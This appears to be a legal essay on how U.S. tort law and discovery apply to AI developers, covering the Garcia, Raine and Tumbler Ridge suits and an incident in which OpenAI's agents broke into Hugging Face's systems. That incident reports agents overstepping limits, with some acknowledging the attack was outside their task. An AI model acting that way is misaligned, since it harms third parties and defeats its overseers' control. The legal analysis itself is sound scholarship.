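A developer also can't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors took the same risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device.

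### Is a model a product?

A company that sells a defective product can be liable to the people it injures, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Under one common test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under another, which is close to the Hand formula, a design is defective if a different one would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost. The company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. If a chatbot discussed suicide with a teenager for hours, the parents could claim that the company should have designed it to end such conversations or should have warned them.

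American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to continue. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive expressly defines software as a product.

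Products liability also has gaps for frontier AI. It generally applies to things that a company sells or distributes, so Ramakrishnan expects it not to cover internal deployment, stolen models and many models that developers give away. Hugging Face could hardly use it against OpenAI, since the research prototype behind most of the attack was never for sale. A model can also work as designed and still be dangerous because its developer stored it carelessly. Jurors in a negligence case can examine the developer's security and testing, while jurors in a products case focus on the finished product.

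### Weil's and Henson's case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how likely and severe the harm is, whether care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

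The law professor Renee Henson has argued that catastrophic harm from AI models belongs in this category. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would apply strict liability to advanced AI more generally. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil mainly objects to negligence because it requires a court to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Some dangerous behavior emerges in ways scientists cannot yet predict or prevent. If no known precaution would have stopped it, the victim may have no negligence claim, even though the developer chose to build the model.

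Strict liability would also spare plaintiffs from proving that a particular missing test caused their injury, though they would still have to prove that the model caused it.

Courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Weil also proposes letting juries award them when a developer risked a larger disaster than the one that occurred, because the company might be unable to pay after a real catastrophe. For example, if an agent tried to disable a national power grid but engineers stopped it after only $1 million of damage, the jury could add damages for the larger disaster that the developer risked.

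### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks that a general rule of strict liability would suppress useful models. A developer would bear all the costs of an accident but collect only part of the benefit when the model helps people. For example, a model that finds flaws in software might help a hundred companies repair their systems and one thief break into a bank. If the developer had to pay for every theft, it would have a strong reason to make the model refuse requests to find flaws, even when answering them does more good than harm. Weil responds that the government should subsidize AI with wide benefits. But a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block risky answers, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could design a separate subsidy for each use.

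Existing law is another obstacle. Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to companies that sell them. The *Third Restatement of Torts*, a widely accepted summary of American injury law, also excludes activities in common usage from strict liability, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be widespread. Legislatures could change these rules, but they would still have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that attacks power stations on its own might qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that only finds flaws in complicated code would. Ramakrishnan argues that any sensible way to decide would weigh risks against benefits, as negligence law already does.

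He also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover unpredictable behavior, because releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. If a developer told a jury it could not control its model, jurors would ask why it released the model. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI company had tried this defense.

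These objections are weaker when the developer itself is using the model. A company that runs a dangerous hacking test is not selling anything, few others run such tests, and the public gets little immediate benefit from them. A narrow strict liability rule for such tests would therefore avoid several of the problems Ramakrishnan describes. He would still prefer negligence, partly because care does not protect a company from strict liability, so a company facing losses larger than its assets has little reason to reduce them further.

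Ramakrishnan's main proposal is to change negligence law so that a plaintiff could reach a jury just by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned. Clear malfunctions would include conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, such as theft, and conduct that plainly violates what society expects of a safe model, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide. The jury could then infer carelessness without seeing the developer's internal records. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

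Courts already allow carelessness to be inferred from some accidents. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The court did not require him to prove who had been careless, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

The Hugging Face attack would fit the proposal well, because a person who did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But if Hugging Face's losses were only financial, such as the cost of an investigation, a judge might rule that OpenAI owed it no duty of care. Ramakrishnan would therefore also extend that duty to financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

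The proposal is harder to apply when a user asks for the harmful behavior. If a model writes malicious code for a thief, it is unclear whether the model malfunctioned or the thief misused a working tool. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, and OpenAI could still persuade the jury that its precautions were reasonable.

### Could a developer be liable for an AI agent as for an employee?

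Employers pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer hired and supervised them carefully. Some scholars would treat AI agents the same way. But an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. A court would have to invent a standard of reasonable behavior for agents that could be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

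The court would also have to decide whether the agent works for the developer or for the customer giving it instructions. Even in a developer's own tests, the parties would dispute whether the agent was doing its job. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and employers can often avoid liability when an employee leaves their work to pursue their own purposes. A California statute, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff must still establish a basis for liability, such as negligence.

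### What each theory covers

When a customer uses a model on the developer's computers, the developer can keep records of what the model did. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy the model and run it privately, and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers who choose the riskier kind of release a perverse advantage, because victims will find it harder to prove that the model caused their harm. But in a negligence case, a jury could find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

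| Theory | Internal deployment | Published weights | Misuse by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Covers carelessness that injures people or damages property | Covers a careless release, but causation may be hard to prove | Possible if the misuse was foreseeable and the judge recognizes a duty |
| Products liability | Usually misses it, because the company has sold nothing | Uncertain, especially if the model is free | Possible if a safer design would have prevented foreseeable misuse |
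| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The best fit, but no court has settled the question | Unlikely under current law once the model leaves the developer's control | Unlikely, because courts usually blame the person who misused the model |
| Liability as for an employee | Possible if a court accepts that an AI agent can commit a wrong | Poor fit, because someone else runs the model | Poor fit, because the agent is following someone else's instructions |

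### *Garcia* and *Raine*

The first major suit over a chatbot built on a large language model was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a character on the company's app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle the case and four related ones.

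The ruling in *Garcia* came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a case. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death or whether the company was careless. The ruling also does not bind other courts. Most injury claims settle, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so it may take many suits to produce a clear rule.

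*Raine v. OpenAI* is at an earlier stage. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. If the Raines can prove the claims about the launch, they will have evidence of how OpenAI acted as well as what ChatGPT said.

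OpenAI denies that it was careless. It says GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including for risks to users' mental health, and that Adam already had a mental illness. Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit* (2025) reports that the company also argues that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to seek help and that he got around its safeguards. The Raines' lawyer accuses OpenAI of shifting the blame. Arguing that Adam got around the safeguards could hurt OpenAI's case if a distressed teenager could easily evade protections against self-harm, because a careful developer might have expected him to try.

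In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, before one judge in San Francisco (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Four of the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it violated a California criminal law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide (Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). On August 4, the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). OpenAI has not been found liable.

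Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued it in federal court. On April 13, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state case was not a reason to dismiss the federal one (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The judge reasoned that the claims differ because a duty to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and OpenAI might have known more about self-harm than about violence toward others, or the reverse (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was at fault.

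By the start of September 2026, people had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Florida also sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers. Eight more state attorneys general announced suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

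### Should OpenAI have warned the police?

The plaintiffs in most of the suicide cases object to what ChatGPT told a user. Two sets of cases about mass shootings also concern whether OpenAI should have told someone else about the user. In one, a woman suing in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

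The other set concerns Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where an 18-year-old killed eight people on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after conversations about gun violence. Its employees discussed calling the police but decided against it, according to press reports. The shooter then opened a second account. Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the attack. They filed 30 more suits in September, and British Columbia also sued (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

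People normally have no legal duty to warn others about a dangerous person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff before he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty arose from the therapist's special relationship with the patient, and California later limited it to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

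OpenAI says it is not in a psychotherapist's position and has no such duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while OpenAI has an enormous number of users, some of whom are writing fiction. If it had to report every worrying conversation, it might send the police after many harmless people and discourage others from asking for help. The comparison with *Tarasoff* is also weaker if the shooter never identified a target.

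The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI did more than carry messages. Its staff examined this user, considered the user dangerous enough to ban, and discussed contacting the police. The company also said after the first suits that its policy is to notify the authorities when conversations reveal an imminent and credible risk to others (NPR, 2026). American courts sometimes require a company that takes on the job of protecting people to do it carefully. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack eight months later.

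The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff* if they can prove that ChatGPT made the attack more likely, because the general rule against liability for failing to help doesn't cover people who add to a danger. The September suits allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to attack (The Guardian, 2026). OpenAI responds that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers don't show what ChatGPT said in its other replies, but the public will be able to see more of the conversations because a judge has ordered their release (Owen, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

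OpenAI also wants the suits moved to British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). If the judge agrees, the American court may never decide whether an AI company has a duty to warn. OpenAI's motions to dismiss were still pending in early December 2026, and no court had ruled on whether the company was negligent.

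### Other defenses

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects a social network from liability for its users' posts, because it prevents plaintiffs from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The statute does not protect a company that helped create the harmful content, and a chatbot writes its own sentences. In a 2023 hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the law for this reason. A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and responded to the user's request. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

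Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over the company's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed crash while using a Snapchat feature that displayed their speed. The appeals court let the case continue because the parents objected to the feature, not to anything a user had published. A claim that a developer failed to monitor its agents is similar because it also concerns the company's own conduct.

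The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits liability for words. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. A higher court might disagree, since people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. But even human authors can be liable for helping with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader used it to commit murder. The publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, a concession a frontier developer would never make. The First Amendment has little relevance when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because the plaintiff is suing over an act, not words.

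Developers can also blame the criminal who misused their model. An intervening crime usually protects a defendant only if it was unforeseeable, and frontier developers regularly publish warnings about how criminals could use their models. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. But judges can decide that liability would be bad policy. Some have refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for that reason, even though shootings are easy to foresee.

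An arbitration clause can send a case to a private decision-maker instead of a court, often without a public record. Courts generally enforce the clauses in companies' terms of service against adults who accept the terms. The clauses are less effective against children, who can usually cancel contracts they have signed. They also may not protect companies other than the one whose terms the user accepted. A federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration over an antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). A bystander shot by a ChatGPT user has usually not agreed to any terms, so OpenAI could not use the shooter's contract to keep the bystander out of court.

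## What can a lawsuit force a developer to reveal?

A plaintiff whose case stays in open court can demand the developer's own records through discovery. The outside investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack saw only the dates that OpenAI let them see. In a lawsuit, the judge decides what OpenAI must hand over, and OpenAI faces penalties if it holds something back. Federal courts and California's state courts, which together have most of the suits against OpenAI, follow broadly similar discovery rules.

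### Keeping the evidence

A company must start keeping evidence as soon as it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. It has to suspend routine deletion of anything that might matter to the case, a step lawyers call a litigation hold.

Some of the most useful evidence at a frontier developer is easy to lose. Agents in a large test can write millions of lines of reasoning, and the company has an ordinary business reason to delete them once the test is over. The model is also evidence, but if the developer has retired it or trained it further, an expert can't run it again to see whether it would behave the same way.

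People who may sue often send the company a letter listing the evidence it should keep. The letter has no legal force of its own, but the company can't later claim it didn't know to keep the evidence. Fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI such a letter about the Hugging Face attack. It did not require OpenAI to show them anything, but Axios reads it as a sign that the states may examine the attack under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws.

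### Surviving a motion to dismiss

Most defendants first ask the judge to throw the case out. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused telephone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete. The Supreme Court ruled against the customers because their complaint did not contain enough facts to make a secret agreement plausible. The Court required such facts partly because discovery is so expensive that a company may settle even a weak case to avoid it.

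The rule is hard on people harmed by internal deployment, because the developer has the facts they need. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI told it. Anyone suing over that attack can now draw on well over a hundred pages of published reports. If a developer stayed silent, the victim might know only that some AI agent had broken in, and a judge could dismiss the suit before discovery revealed anything more.

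In federal court, a motion to dismiss doesn't automatically stop discovery, but judges often pause it until they have ruled.

### Documents, systems and witnesses

The main tool is a written request for documents, including emails, chat messages, databases and source code. The other side normally has 30 days to respond and can object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

When material is too large or too sensitive to copy, a plaintiff can inspect it where it is kept. The New York Times did this after it sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training ChatGPT on its articles. OpenAI put laptops in a room in San Francisco, where the newspaper's lawyers and experts could search the training data under tight controls. The Times and the other publishers in the case complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and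 search results from one of the laptops (News Plaintiffs, 2026). An expert could test an unreleased model in a similar room without taking away a copy.

Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in a deposition. Federal rules allow each side ten depositions of up to seven hours, unless the judge permits more. A plaintiff can question a specific person, such as the engineer who responded to an alarm, or can list topics and require the company to send someone prepared to discuss them. Listing topics is useful with a frontier developer because no single employee is likely to know how a model was trained, tested and approved, and the company has to collect the answers from its staff.

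### Relevance and proportionality

A plaintiff can ask only for material that is relevant to a claim or defense in the case. The request must also be proportional, so the judge weighs its burden against the importance of the dispute, the money at stake, each side's resources and how much the material would help. The judge also considers which side already has the information, which usually favors someone suing a frontier developer. California's state courts allow slightly broader requests, for anything relevant to the subject of the case.

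In its November 2026 suit, for example, California could ask for every message about the June 27 alarm, after which OpenAI let the hacking test continue. Those messages bear directly on what the company knew, and there are probably few of them. A request for every safety test OpenAI has ever run would be much harder to defend.

| Material | What it could show | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Which dangers the developer had measured before the harm | Tests of unrelated dangers, such as biological weapons in a case about suicide, are probably irrelevant |
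| Release decisions | Who approved the launch, what they had read and whether they cut testing short | Legal advice about the launch is privileged |
| Incident logs | What the model did and when staff found out | The company may have deleted them, or they may contain other people's private data |
| Staff warnings | That the company knew about the danger | Employees may have given them only in conversation |
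| The model itself | Whether the behavior happens again | A judge would probably allow supervised testing but not a copy |

A plaintiff can also subpoena people and companies outside the lawsuit, such as a cloud provider or an independent evaluator. But an American court has little power over witnesses abroad. OpenAI gives this as one reason to move the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

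### Legal advice

Confidential communications between a company and its lawyers are privileged if their purpose is legal advice, which means the other side can't see them. Documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare for a lawsuit have similar but weaker protection. The underlying facts are never privileged. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told their company's lawyers about bribes abroad, but the government could still question those employees about the bribes.

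A developer can't hide a failed evaluation by sending the results to a lawyer. If the two sides disagree about whether a document is privileged, the judge can inspect it privately (in camera review). In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the New York Times case, rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over a group of emails and Slack messages because the messages did not contain legal advice. They concerned OpenAI's training process and its deletion of books from a pirate library, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

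Companies often dispute whether they must hand over their accident reports in a lawsuit. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to lawyers for the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A frontier developer that routinely investigates serious incidents would probably have to hand over its reports too. It would have a better chance of keeping a report private if it asked a law firm to run a separate investigation purely to prepare its defense.

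### Twenty million conversations

The largest dispute over an AI company's records began over the deletion of ChatGPT conversations. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all conversations it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to erase. The district judge, Sidney Stein, affirmed the order in June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). That fall, Judge Wang ended OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations.

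The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) argued in its objection that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were unrelated to the claim that ChatGPT reproduced articles. It called the request a fishing expedition and also offered general data on how people had used ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*.

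Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She found that even those that contained no Times article were relevant to OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the new product competes with the original. Those conversations can still show whether people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. She also cited a case in which another judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a whole sample of 5 million prompts and answers. OpenAI objected that its sample contained entire conversations, which reveal far more about a person than a single question does.

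Judge Stein affirmed her order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found three protections sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the material. He also distinguished the users from people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily (National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026)).

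The same reasoning could help in a case about safeguards. OpenAI points to ChatGPT's many refusals in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, but one person's chats can't show how often the safeguards fail. A plaintiff could ask for a sample of other conversations about violence to find out. The privacy objection would be stronger there, since people who discuss violence or suicide with a chatbot have more to lose if someone identifies them.

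The dispute continued after the order. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered a version of the sample from which an AI tool had removed 19 billion pieces of text, more than a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered it to hand over 88 million more conversations and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

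### Penalties for hiding or losing evidence

If a company disobeys a discovery order, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, bar it from using certain evidence, or treat a disputed fact as proved. In extreme cases, the judge can decide the lawsuit against the company.

The penalties for losing electronic records depend on why a company lost them. If the company failed to take reasonable care and the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the missing records were unfavorable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. Forgetting to switch off an automatic deletion system would usually not justify that instruction.

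The publishers asked for several of these penalties on July 9, 2026. They allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and kept deleting them after the judge's May 2025 order. They also accuse it of misleading the court about what it could search. OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, had sworn that the company could not search a large set of conversations for specific text. Judge Wang found him poorly prepared for his first deposition and ordered a second. According to the publishers, he then revealed that OpenAI had been searching its data for their articles all along and had a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details already removed.

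These are one side's accusations. OpenAI had earlier told the court that those conversations came from the same pool as the 20 million and added nothing new. It did not immediately comment on the July motion, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

If the publishers are right, it took them fourteen motions, eleven hearings and more than two years to learn what OpenAI could search. A judge cannot easily check a developer's claim that a search is technically impossible, and the parents of one injured child could not afford to litigate the point for two years. A developer could make the same claim about searching its agents' transcripts.

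### Apple's early access to OpenAI's files

Discovery normally starts only after the two sides have met to plan it, but a judge can order some of it sooner. Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had taken trade secrets to help OpenAI build consumer devices. Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request for early discovery on October 13, while OpenAI's request to dismiss the case was still pending.

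Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that the defendants had 14 days to respond to the order, or five for material they had already collected. They had to provide existing forensic images (exact copies of a device's storage), one defendant's chat messages with another witness, and guides for interviewing Apple employees. Apple could question three people within 30 days of receiving everything, and could also seek to depose the company.

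The judge refused a request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, leaving that request for ordinary discovery. He also postponed every request that used the phrase "Apple Originated Information" because the phrase was too vague, and gave Apple five days to propose a better definition.

Judge Davila agreed with OpenAI that complying would be onerous, and called its complaint about Apple rummaging through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous". But Apple had already identified the secrets it thought were stolen, and the judge accepted that logs and other traces on the devices might disappear. The next day, Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to copy the devices of 14 employees. The trial is set for July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI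 won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

A company whose systems an AI agent had broken into could make the same argument, since the developer may delete the agent's logs within weeks. The company would do best to request the transcripts of a particular test on particular dates. A request for everything the developer knows about its agents would probably get the same answer as Apple's request about batteries.

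### Demands before a lawsuit

Attorneys general and federal agencies can demand documents without suing, so they don't need a plausible complaint first. They use subpoenas or similar orders called civil investigative demands. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation, or just because it wants assurance that there has been none. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information.

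The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer questions for a general study. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and how they limit harm to children.

These powers could extend to a near miss that no private person can sue over. Alabama's subpoena about the Hugging Face attack also covers other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, whether or not they hurt anybody. But Alabama issued it under a law against deceptive trade practices, and OpenAI could object that an internal hacking test has little to do with deceiving consumers. A company that objects can decline to answer until a judge orders it to. California, which accuses OpenAI of resisting its subpoenas, can now request the same records through discovery in its own lawsuit, where a judge is already in charge.

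Officials usually keep what they collect confidential unless they use it in court, so an attorney general may know that a safeguard failed months before the people it was supposed to protect find out.

### What the public gets to see

Most discovery never becomes public. Early in a case, the judge usually issues a protective order that limits who may see sensitive material and what they may do with it. The most restrictive category often allows only the other side's outside lawyers and experts to read a document, so even the plaintiff may never see important evidence. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge can bar a newspaper from publishing what it learned through discovery in a lawsuit to which it was a party.

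Once someone files a document with the court, the public generally has a right to see it, so a party that wants to seal it, or keep it secret, has to give the judge a good reason. In July 2025, Judge Wang refused to seal filings that OpenAI said contained sensitive details of its technology (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025)). Outsiders can also ask for access. In Georgia, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County (2025) unsealed records from a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI at the request of a New York University law clinic. Neither side opposed the request.

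Judge Corley's order of December 3, 2026, in the Tumbler Ridge cases shows how a court can separate dangerous material from the rest. OpenAI and Sam Altman wanted all of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. According to Owen, the judge found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons, and that sealing everything was especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations.

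OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation as reasons for secrecy. The judge replied that the police had not asked for secrecy, British Columbia opposed it, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. OpenAI also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law against disclosing people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT.

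The judge allowed narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, including of tactical advice and instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to propose a way of filing those conversations under seal, and the rest are due for release on December 8. She refused the plaintiffs' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases, so removing them would have hidden much of what the lawsuits are about.

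Settlements can keep even more from the public. A company may pay on condition that the plaintiff says nothing and returns or destroys the documents. The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did not announce the terms of their settlement, and the company's records will not come out at a trial. Reuters' *Hidden Injustice* (2019) examined 115 of the largest groups of defective product cases in federal court over two decades and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half.

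Keeping disclosed documents confidential has advantages. In *Confidentiality, Protective Orders, and Public Access to the Courts* (1991), the law professor Arthur Miller argued that companies hand over documents more readily when they know competitors won't read them. Without that assurance, they would contest each one, and the plaintiff would wait longer for compensation. Frontier developers also hold other people's private conversations and records that could help criminals, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards.

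But these reasons rarely justify sealing a whole file. A judge can redact the working method and still let the public read that the company knew its safeguard failed one time in ten. A Florida statute forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard. A similar rule for AI cases would need an exception for information that is itself dangerous, and judges would need help to recognize that information.

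### Discovery as regulation

In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), the law professor Diego Zambrano argued that discovery helps regulate companies as well as settle disputes. Congress often relies on private lawsuits to enforce statutes in areas such as employment discrimination and competition, and Zambrano compares discovery in these cases to an agency's subpoena power. A company that knows it may have to hand over its files has a reason to behave better, and so do its competitors. Judges should therefore count this public benefit when they decide whether a discovery request is worth its cost.

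The comparison fits frontier AI imperfectly. Congress and the states have not authorized private people to enforce AI safety rules, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets them sue. Discovery against frontier developers comes mainly from injury and copyright suits, and it covers safety only when the plaintiff's claim involves safety.

Law professor Wendy Wagner argues in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that injury suits can uncover information that regulators miss. Companies know more about the dangers of their products than regulators do, and have little reason to volunteer bad news. An agency with a small staff may not know which document to ask for. A plaintiff's lawyer paid only after winning has a strong reason to keep looking, and can question employees under oath. Wagner's examples include tobacco, where lawsuits brought out internal documents that regulators had never obtained. She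 regards these suits as a supplement to regulation when the company holds most of the information. AI developers are in that position with their unreleased models.

The most common objection is cost. Discovery is fairly cheap in a typical federal case. Emery Lee and Thomas Willging (2009) surveyed lawyers for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, and found that the median case with some discovery cost plaintiffs $15,000 and defendants $20,000, including lawyers' fees. Suits against frontier developers are far from typical. Wilf-Townsend (2026) noted in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that the New York Times litigation had more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026. OpenAI and the Times can afford this, but most injured people depend on lawyers who will advance the money in the hope of a large award.

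Defendants also complain that plaintiffs file suits with little factual support in order to search their records for evidence, or to force a settlement. *Twombly* and the proportionality rule already limit this. With frontier AI, the more likely problem seems to be that a victim with a good claim won't know enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

A more worrying objection is that people write less down when they expect lawyers to read it. Google set employees' internal chats to disappear after 24 hours by default and kept that setting when it should have been preserving evidence. In 2023 a federal judge let jurors in an antitrust case brought by Epic Games assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google. If safety researchers learned to raise doubts only in conversation, a developer would lose information it needs to prevent accidents, and a court would have less evidence afterward.

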